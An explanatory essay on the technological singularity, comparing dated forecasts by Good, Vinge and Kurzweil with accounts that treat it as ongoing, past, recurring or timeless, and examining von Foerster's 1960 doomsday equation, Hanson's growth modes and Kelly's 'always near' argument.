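# The technological singularity as a present, past or recurring condition, compared with forecasts of a single future event

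## The singularity as an event with a date: Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The technological singularity is a proposed break in human history that runaway technological progress would cause. In the usual account, people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds a better one, and events soon move beyond human understanding and control. Most versions centre on superintelligence, intelligence that far exceeds the best human performance in practically every field. Writers disagree about whether the break is the speed of change, the arrival of superhuman minds or people's resulting inability to predict the future.

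Most writers on the technological singularity place it in the future, and several have named a year. A smaller group argues that it has already begun, that it ended long ago, that it has happened more than once, or that it looks close from any date. Some of them are promoting the idea, and others want to play it down. The forecasts they depart from developed between the late 1950s and 2005.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

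The word "singularity" entered the discussion without a predicted date. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam published a memorial article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* about his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician whose work shaped the design of the modern computer and who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. In Ulam's paraphrase, the acceleration gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance because its value grows without limit. Ulam's account is a single second-hand sentence that mentions no superhuman machine and no cause other than acceleration.

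I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a cause in 1965, in an article on what he called the first ultraintelligent machine. His argument takes only a few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
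3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) uses Ulam's report and Good's paragraph as its two early examples of the idea. Sandberg reads both as describing accelerated technological change that rapidly leads to a state in which the present human condition would be challenged. Only Good explains why the acceleration should be self-reinforcing.

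The first three steps follow almost entirely from the definition, so the argument depends mostly on step four. Each machine might design a slightly better successor, but if each gain were smaller or harder to find than the last, the sequence would level off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement must trigger on average more than one further improvement of similar size for the process to keep growing. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in total, including itself, before the process dies out. At 1.1, the process grows until it reaches a physical limit. Good gives no argument in his paragraph that the average exceeds one. This process is called recursive self-improvement, in which an intelligent system improves its own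 design or its successor's, and each improvement helps produce the next.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, which counts against his timing but doesn't affect his argument.

### Vinge's threshold

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) turned Good's intelligence explosion into the event most people now have in mind. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, prepared the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. Because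 a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be renewed indefinitely, Vinge gave dates. He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range with about four years left.

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network and its users might become a single superhuman entity. People and computers might become so closely linked that one could reasonably regard the users as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his thirty-year forecast on the steady improvement in hardware, for which he relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec.

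Vinge used the term intelligence amplification for routes to superhuman intelligence that enhance people's abilities. He thought these were very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test in existence. He considered the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool the fastest-moving project on his list, and thought it might bring on the singularity before anything else did. These routes make the threshold hard to locate. Vinge wrote that every improvement in access to information is in some sense a gain over natural intelligence. If so, people crossed part of the distance long ago, and there is no obvious point at which a useful network becomes a superhuman one.

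In Vinge's account, a runaway follows whatever the route. Greater intelligence speeds up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence in still less time. He explained the jump by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each change in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. Vinge expected the change to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved. When he asked what would come next, he was thinking in months or days.

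Vinge called the event a singularity because it is the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem early, because their work was to write specific stories about what technology might do, and they increasingly met what he called an opaque wall across the future. To show how hard prediction would be, he distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, which people can imagine. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind, and people have little basis for imagining it. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at any speed, would add up to a single human insight.

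Later in the essay, Vinge himself made predictions about the period after the singularity. He wrote that strongly superhuman entities would communicate at very high bandwidth, that they might copy and merge parts of themselves, and that the idea of a separate self would lose much of its importance. So even in its best-known statement, the claim that prediction fails is a matter of degree.

Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, so that computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If that was right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance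 would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it. There would be very powerful machines and a golden age of sorts, but progress would end and no machine would wake up. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann, though he had used the word, still seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress.

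### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether runaway growth has a date built into it depends on the kind of growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 1,024 after twenty years. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite in every year, however distant.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes an example from Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once human-level AIs do the work, and run on the processors they design, each doubling of speed halves the calendar time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, the fourth three months, and so on. This infinite series of intervals sums to four years, so the formula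 gives an infinite speed at the end of the fourth year.

Sandberg writes the growth of knowledge as X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it grows and g is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises more than in proportion to the stock, and X becomes infinite at a finite date. The speeds in the example follow the curve 4/(4 − t), with t in years, for which φ is 2.

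Sandberg found few people, if any, who expect a real quantity to become infinite. He argues that a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date can still fit the present or the near future well, and that factors missing from the model take over before that date. Physicists similarly treat singularities in their equations as a warning of an abrupt change of regime.

Chalmers distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. The two are logically independent, since machines could become faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse. He traces the argument for a speed explosion to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. A speed explosion alone would produce only Vinge's weakly superhuman mind.

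### Kurzweil's curve

The most often quoted dates come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and software entrepreneur. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level AI for 2029, as measured by the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in written conversation. He set the singularity itself at 2045. His general definition, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* also quotes, describes "a future period" of very rapid change, whereas Vinge described an event.

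Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In the 2001 version, as Sandberg describes it, an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the methods it has already produced to make the next ones, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. Kurzweil also argues that people put more resources into a process such as computation as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, but in his account another method then replaces it and the overall growth continues.

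Double exponential growth is faster than exponential growth, but it still doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. Its doubling times shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum grows without limit, whereas the halving intervals in Yudkowsky's example add up to four years. Kurzweil accepted this, writing that mathematically there is no rupture and growth rates remain finite, though extremely large, and that the break appears only from the limited standpoint of people looking ahead. He conceded more on this point in 2006, in reply to the writer Kevin Kelly.

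Kurzweil's curve has no break to mark the date of the singularity, so he had to choose a point on it. In a passage headed "Setting a Date for the Singularity", he estimated the capacity of one human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second, or 10^26 for some ten billion people. He projected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10^26 calculations per second and the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computation, enough for a billion such purchases. The machine intelligence created in one year would then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing, and he chose 2045 on that basis.

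The factor of a billion is a judgement about how large an increase counts as the singularity. Kurzweil expected a year's new computing capacity to match all living human brains in the early 2030s, but he explicitly declined to call that the singularity because it would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. If that capacity doubled every year, a threshold of a million would be reached ten years sooner than a threshold of a billion, in 2035, with no change in the facts about technology. Inferring intelligence from calculations per second also assumes that software will make full use of the hardware.

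In 2024 Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which kept both dates but shifted the emphasis of the definition. It describes the singularity as the point at which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to external computing power, expanding their intelligence millions of times over. The earlier measure compared the machine intelligence produced in a year with all human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if both thresholds were reached in the same year. The 2005 book already included the merger, but the shift suggests that Kurzweil has held to 2045 more firmly than to his definition of the singularity.

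### A threshold or a mark on a curve

Vinge's and Kurzweil's accounts differ in structure, although readers often take the two as the main forecasters of one event, and their similar dates encourage this. Vinge describes a threshold, the first intelligence greater than human, with runaway change after it. He estimates that somebody will cross the threshold between 2005 and 2030. Kurzweil describes a smooth curve and names the year in which it passes a level that he chose.

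Vinge and Kurzweil differ most clearly on what happens after human-level AI. Vinge thought there was little doubt that people who could build a machine equal to themselves could build more intelligent beings shortly afterwards, so for him human equivalence is practically the trigger. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later. Ten years of human-level machines without upheaval would therefore count heavily against Vinge's forecast but would be consistent with Kurzweil's.

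In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted writers on the singularity into three schools, which focus on accelerating change, the limit of prediction and the intelligence explosion. He argued that the schools' core claims support each other but that their strong claims tend to contradict each other. Someone who extends a smooth trend past the arrival of superhuman minds, as Kurzweil does, assumes that those minds will not steepen the trend, whereas Good expected that they would. Such a forecast also predicts events that Vinge considered unpredictable.

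Progress can also cross a threshold without accelerating first. Sandberg gives a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low start. People are poor at distinguishing levels of ability far below their own, so for a long time they see almost no progress. They are then generally surprised when machine intelligence passes through and beyond the narrow human range, although it has risen at the same rate throughout.

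The passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it is called the takeoff, and the dispute between Vinge and Kurzweil is largely about how long it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, machine intelligence first passes the human level, then reaches a crossover at which most of the inputs to further growth come from the AI itself, matches the capability of all human civilisation, and finally becomes what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Vinge's days or months are at the fast end of this scale, and Kurzweil's sixteen years are towards the slow end.

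### What would count as a singularity

Bostrom had examined the term much earlier, in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, including Bostrom. He noted that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, used the term for at least three separate claims: that technological development will at some point become extremely fast (which he labelled verticality), that superintelligence will come into existence, and that nobody can know what lies on the other side (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the speed and the superintelligence arrived but the future remained predictable, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. He regarded this as a question about words, but one that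 people had to settle before they could usefully disagree.

He wanted to drop unpredictability from the definition. The claim that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity is very strong, and anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events, since no present action would have foreseeable effects. He also thought the claim false, because a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and its values would come from its makers unless they blundered, so knowing the makers' values would reveal a good deal about the world afterwards. In his reply, Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable but conceded that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him. He was prepared to defend the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality from past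 progress, and less knowable. Transpolitica takes a similar position, holding that nobody can say what new intentions superintelligent beings will form but that one can still reasonably expect profound changes.

Separating these meanings matters for dating the singularity because each needs a different test. Researchers can measure speed, at least in principle, once they agree on what to measure, and they can compare a machine's performance with that of the best people. Unpredictability, however, depends on the observer. A farmer in 1700 could not have foreseen the year 2000, so on a broad reading of the term, that farmer also faced a singularity.

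Amnon Eden, who co-edited a 2013 collection of essays by supporters and critics of the singularity, concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the twenty-first century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is growth at an increasing pace in some quantity, which different authors measure in anything from calculations per second per dollar to economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history that may last hours or decades. Superintelligence may belong to machines or to enhanced people, and Eden warned that these are very different prospects, since writers tend to present the machine version as a danger and the human version as a triumph.

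Eden explained discontinuity by comparing it to the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole. Nothing that crosses this boundary can come back, not even light, so nobody outside can see what happens within. A speaker who uses the metaphor may therefore mean either a point of no return or a limit of prediction. A traveller who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing in particular when crossing the horizon, a feature that the metaphor tends to lose.

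Eden's criteria are useful, but they fit the history less neatly than he suggests. Von Neumann's remark, which Eden calls the canonical definition, includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. Eden and his colleagues left superintelligence out of their own definition in 2013 because they considered it implied. Kurzweil includes acceleration and superintelligence, but says the discontinuity depends on the observer. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses as a critic, accepts that superintelligence may well be coming and that evolution of every kind has been speeding up. But he sees no reason to think the next step in the growth of complex systems is any more important than earlier ones, which would make the singularity one of a series.

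### Four alternatives to a future date

Eden found that writers disagreed about whether the singularity was an event or a period, and whether it was unique or had happened before. In a dated forecast, it is a unique event that is still to come, at a stated time or within a stated range of years. Other answers to these two questions give four other kinds of account.

In an ongoing account, the singularity is a period that has already begun and that people are now living through. People who hold this view usually no longer insist that the change must be sudden or obvious. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk made declarations of this kind in 2025 and 2026.

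Some accounts place the singularity in the past, usually in the industrial revolution. They have to rely on acceleration and discontinuity, because no machine of the eighteenth or nineteenth century was superintelligent. For that reason, Vinge would not have called such an event a singularity, though von Neumann's sentence would allow the term.

On a recurring account, there have been several singularities or intelligence explosions, and another is due or under way. Unlike the other three accounts, this one allows a future date for the next singularity even though it would not be the first.

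On a timeless account, no date is special, since exponential growth makes the singularity look as close to an observer in 1900 as to one in 2045. A machine that set off Good's intelligence explosion would refute this account, but not the view that the singularity was the industrial revolution.

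## World growth read as one final date or as repeated jumps

Estimates of world population and output go back many thousands of years and show that growth has sped up enormously. Some writers fit a single curve to this record that becomes infinite at a date in the twenty-first century. Robin Hanson instead fits a series of steady growth rates separated by jumps, so in his account the singularity recurs. Both approaches produce forecasts, and the date given by the best-known single-curve forecast has now arrived.

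### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) wrote in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Their forecast has nothing to do with intelligent machines, and the paper uses "singularity" only in its mathematical sense.

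Their argument starts from ordinary population growth. If births exceed deaths by a fixed percentage each year, the population grows exponentially. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the example of bacteria in ideal conditions. Biologists usually add that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so the population's growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off.

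Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people might do the opposite, because they can communicate. In the language of game theory, they can form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player against nature, and a larger coalition may be a more effective one. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the population. If N is the population and t the year, the assumption is:

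dN/dt = aN, where a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a is the growth rate, and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. This is the equation that Sandberg uses for the growth of knowledge, with φ equal to 1 + 1/k. Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives:

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t)

The right-hand side is a straight line that falls to zero in the year t₀. When k is close to 1, the left-hand side is almost exactly 1/N, the reciprocal of the population. A reciprocal of zero means an infinite population, so any downward slope gives the equation a finite end date. On a fixed area, land per person is proportional to 1/N, so it falls in nearly the same way. The formula gives about 4.9 hectares per person in 1960, falling by about 0.073 hectares a year. At that rate, land per person reaches zero in 67 years.

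To find the constants, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population reaching back to the time of Christ and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. The result was:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of this curve. The end date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The exponent was so close to 1 that the population on the curve doubles each time roughly half of the time left before the end date has passed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the curve's doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

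Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same equation and the evidence of their own day. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. If growth follows a hyperbola, observers in different centuries should all arrive at the same year, with later observers doing so more precisely.

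The formula works less well when extended into the distant past. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is conceivable, but it puts the first person 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe by any estimate. The three noticed this and treated it as part of the fun. They explained that the formula describes people who communicate, so it has no meaning for times before such people existed.

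### How population left the curve

The table compares the formula with the actual population at the start of several years. The actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 51.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 32.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
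| 2026 | 0.9 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the formula predicted world population well, and when it was wrong, its estimates were too low. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its accuracy began to decline only around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, similarly found that the population was higher than predicted in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday date.

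Growth had started to slow long before that. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, it peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, when the formula implied only 1.55 per cent. The population therefore rose above the curve for a while, which hid the slowdown that followed. By 1993 the formula implied growth of 2.9 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate. It would have taken three decades to see from the totals alone that the mechanism had failed.

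The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error, which runs until 2032. Moving the end date to 2032 and leaving the other constants unchanged still gives about 29 billion people at the start of 2026, more than three times the real number.

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that the choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but its margin of error spans eleven years, which is too wide to identify a particular day.

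It is less clear how seriously the three meant the rest. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). In his account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules can't predict a system that regulates itself, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The last part of the paper supports this account. In it, von Foerster and colleagues proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

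The global birth rate is now slightly less than half the 1960 rate, according to MacEachern, who is quoted in Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13*. IBTimes UK attributes the fall to easier access to contraception, women's education and employment, and the growth of cities. Cohen complained that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. That criticism is fair to the equation but not to the paper, which ends by recommending smaller families.

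Besides the newspaper articles, researchers marked the anniversary by meeting in Vienna that day to discuss threats to civilisation, including superintelligent computers, and whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*. Participants cited acid rain and the ozone layer as cases where alarming forecasts had led governments to act. The 1960 paper is hard to count as another such case, because the causes of falling birth rates would have existed without it.

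Some of the coverage got the mathematics wrong. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, a summary of a report by the technology site Ars Technica, describes the model as exponential. An exponential model could not have produced a doomsday date, because exponential growth stays finite at any given time.

### A cancelled singularity

In the essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) took the hyperbola more seriously. He interpreted it as the result of a real feedback loop between people and technology. More people make more discoveries, and better technology allows the world to support more people, which speeds up discovery further. In the 1960s the second half of the loop stopped working. Technology continued to make people richer, but they no longer used the extra wealth to have more children, so it no longer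 led to more researchers.

Alexander thought that AI might restore the feedback loop. If a company can buy computers that do research, it can turn money into researchers without waiting for people to be born and grow up. Wealth would then speed up discovery, discovery would add to wealth, and hyperbolic growth could resume. He labelled the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The essay's title puts the decisive event in the past, but it describes a singularity that failed to arrive and might still happen.

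The word "cancelled" wrongly suggests that population could have followed the curve to its final date. A population can't grow faster than its birth rate, even if nobody dies. In the early 1960s there were about 35 births a year for every thousand people, which caps growth at 3.5 per cent a year. The formula's growth rate passes 3.5 per cent in about 1999, so even if the birth rate had not fallen, population would have dropped below the curve a generation before the final date. By 2017 the formula implied growth of 10 per cent a year.

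The mid-century acceleration also came partly from medicine, sanitation and better food, which quickly cut death rates in many countries while birth rates stayed high. A death rate can fall from high to low only once, so this source of growth would have run out whatever parents decided. Smaller families made growth slow sooner, but it would not have led to a singularity even if families had stayed large.

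The argument is stronger for economic output, which has no such ceiling from human biology. David Roodman, an economist at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tested it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of the world's total output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and a model in which the growth rate can depend on the size of the economy. Unlike the 1960 formula, his model includes random shocks, such as a plague or a run of inventions, that push the economy off its path. Growth then continues from the new level. The model therefore gives a range of possible end dates, with a median of 2047.

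Roodman took the projection of infinite output in 2047 as evidence that the world economy, judged by its long history, is unstable and does not tend towards the steady growth economists usually assume. He did not expect output to actually become infinite. When he added natural resources that production can use up, the economy in his model could also collapse. His date is two years after Kurzweil's 2045, but the agreement means little, because Kurzweil based his date on a chosen level of computing power, while Roodman extrapolated from a history that is mostly about farming.

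Growth over the last half-century fits Roodman's model poorly, as it did the 1960 formula. World output grew faster in the 1960s than in any decade since, whereas a hyperbola implies accelerating growth. Because the model treats shocks at different times as independent, fifty years of disappointing growth can only be a run of bad luck, after which the acceleration resumes. Alexander's explanation for those years implies that the old trend will not return by itself. On his view, a forecast of 2047 depends on AI doing the work of the missing researchers, and the historical data contain no information about when that will happen.

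### Hanson's growth modes

The slowdown is unsurprising on Hanson's reading. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he found that a combination of three exponentials fitted two million years of world output well, using population as a proxy for output in the earliest periods. He treated each exponential as a way of life, or growth mode, with its own constant doubling time, and called the three modes hunting, farming and industry. In his model, growth accelerates almost entirely during the changes from one mode to the next, so it should be steady within the industrial era.

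He restated the idea for general readers in 2008, in *Economics of the Singularity*, an article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The round figures there are:

| Mode | Doubling time of the economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

The forecast assumes that the next changeover will resemble the last two. The industrial economy doubles every fifteen years, or about 780 weeks. If the next mode is 60 times faster, the world economy will double every 13 weeks and grow sixteenfold in a year. If it is 280 times faster, the economy will double in just under three weeks and grow more than 200,000-fold in a year.

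The 2000 paper gives even shorter times. Its doubling times were 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years, so the speed-ups were about 250 and 140, and the next economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Most of the difference comes from the industrial figure. The world economy has never sustained a doubling time of 6.3 years, which is Hanson's estimate for the industrial mode alone. He regarded the world of 2000 as still a mixture of farming and industry. At the growth rate of about 3 per cent a year typical of recent decades, the economy takes about 23 years to double. Applying the 2008 speed-ups to that figure would give a doubling time of one to five months. All the projected doubling times describe a world unlike the present one, but they differ by a factor of about fifteen.

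Hanson therefore expects a future transition, as do the forecasters who give a date, but he thinks it would be the latest of several. If a singularity is a sudden and lasting jump in the growth rate, farming and industry each brought one. Some writers consider the industrial revolution to have been the singularity itself. Hanson thought the most likely cause of the next jump was machines able to do nearly all human work. Factories can build more machines quickly, but people still take about twenty years to raise and train. Once machines can replace people, the whole workforce can grow as fast as factories can build machines.

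Hanson's timing rests on another regularity. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred during each earlier mode, or about eight or nine doublings. If the industrial mode follows this pattern, it will end after similar growth. Hanson concluded in 2000 that the record weakly suggested a new mode within the next century. The evidence is weak because the forecast relies on a sample of two changeovers. A third might be much smaller or might not happen. The fitted curves also don't explain why one mode should give way to another after output has grown a few hundredfold.

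Events since 1960 favour Hanson's account over a single hyperbola, but only partly. Output has grown steadily, which fits his industrial mode. Population fits neither account, because its growth rate has fallen by more than half since 1963, and an exponential needs a constant rate. Output would also grow steadily if industry were the last mode, so its steady growth is not evidence that another jump will come.

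### Figures that nobody counted

Both readings depend on estimates for periods when no one took a world census. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this his main objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the early population figures economists use are largely guesses by a few historians, and too unreliable to establish that growth sped up smoothly over thousands of years. Without those figures, the case for a hyperbola depends heavily on the burst of growth around the industrial revolution, which might equally be a single change from slow to fast growth with no general law behind it.

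The 1960 paper shows how thin the early evidence can be. The sources von Foerster and colleagues list for their estimates include two encyclopaedias, *The World Almanac*, and a 1906 *Harper's Book of Facts*. They tried to discard figures copied from one another, but that can't make a guess about the Roman world more accurate.

The earliest part of their curve now looks wrong. Their formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, while the US Census Bureau's table of published estimates ranges from about 170 million to 400 million. The curve's close fit to 24 estimates shows only that it agrees with those estimates, which have since changed by a factor of two to four, far more than the 7 per cent by which they differed from the curve.

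Errors of that size affect whether modern growth looks gradual or sudden. The formula gives about 580 million people in 1700, close to the usual modern figure of about 600 million. Growth from 95 million to 580 million over seventeen centuries means a doubling every 650 years. If the population was already 400 million at the start and grew to 600 million, the doubling time was about 2,900 years. In the first case growth was accelerating well before the factories, while in the second the population had barely been growing and the modern acceleration looks like a sudden break.

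Garfinkel's objection also weakens Hanson's figures, but it does less damage to his overall account, which needs only a slow era and a fast one. No plausible revision of the ancient figures removes that contrast, though the size of the jump is uncertain. Farming-era doubling times of 650 and 2,900 years would mean that the industrial economy grew about 43 or 190 times faster than the farming economy. Another jump of the same size from a 15-year doubling time would produce an economy that doubles in four months or in one month. The foraging-era doubling time is much less certain, because it covers most of two million years, for which the evidence of population size is only indirect.

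### What the choice of curve settles in advance

Better data would narrow these ranges, but much of the answer depends on the type of equation, which the forecaster chooses first. If a quantity of size N grows at a rate proportional to N^ε, and its current growth rate is g, the formula becomes infinite after a time of 1/(εg). In the 1960 fit, ε was about 1.01, so growth of 1.5 per cent a year leaves 66 years. At the same growth rate, an ε of 0.1 would leave about 670 years, and an ε of 0.01 about 6,700.

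Since ε is Sandberg's φ minus 1, any positive ε, however small, implies a final date, while zero (exponential growth) and negative values do not. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed a positive value because they had argued that larger populations cooperate better. They could then use their data to estimate when the population would become infinite, but hardly to test whether it would. Assuming a single exponential rules out a final date just as firmly. No set of historical estimates could distinguish an ε of zero from one of 0.01, although only the second implies a final date.

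A hyperbola that has missed its date can also be refitted with a later one. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the 1960 model, suggests moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising k to 1.17, which it calls a reasonably good fit. The new curve fits the long-run past but still requires growth to speed up from here, whereas the United Nations projects that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly, according to IBTimes UK.

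*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from 2026, applies the same method to AI. Its author fitted hyperbolas to five measures, including test scores, the cost of running a model and the interval between major releases. For four of them, the fit kept improving as the end date moved later, because a hyperbola with a very distant end date is almost a straight line. The best date for each of these was therefore just the latest one the author had let the computer try. The fifth measure, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, did give a particular date, in 2034. The author concluded that the machines were improving steadily while people's excitement about them was accelerating. Five short series can't support much of a conclusion about either, but the exercise does show that an end date comes from the method rather than the data if it keeps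 moving whenever the search range is extended.

A single exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, but a series of Hanson's exponentials can. Suppose that each mode lasts for eight doublings and is 60 times faster than the one before. The industrial mode, with a doubling time of 15 years, then lasts 120 years. The next lasts two years, the one after it about twelve days, and the one after that less than five hours. Even if the jumps never stop, they all fit into about 122 years, so Hanson's steps would lead to a finite-time singularity, as the hyperbola does. His forecast depends only on the next jump, and he differs from those who use the hyperbola partly in how far he extends the pattern.

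Even the prediction of that next jump comes from comparing whole eras. The jump can't be predicted from the growth curve within any one era, because an exponential has the same shape at every point. In 2006 Kevin Kelly used that property to argue that the singularity is always near.

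## Kevin Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, published *The Singularity Is Always Near* in 2006 on The Technium, a blog where he was drafting a book about technology. He agreed with Kurzweil that technology was speeding up, and he thought that computers and the web were changing the world, but he disputed that the change was leading up to one special moment. In a later update, he wrote that every point on an exponential curve, past, present or future, is a singularity, and that the concept is therefore "meaningless". By "always right now", a phrase in the same passage, he meant that no date qualifies as the singularity more than any other, not that the singularity has arrived. His essay is the main example of a timeless account of the singularity.

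In a short note, Kelly explained that he reposted the essay in 2026 because people still thought they were living through a technological singularity, which he called an ongoing illusion. He wrote that the singularity will always appear to be about to happen, even if the point of the shift has already passed. That last clause doesn't fit well with calling the singularity "meaningless", because a meaningless event can't have a point at which it happens. The mismatch goes back to the essay, whose two main arguments are that an exponential curve has no special point and that a real transition is coming but the people inside it can't perceive it.

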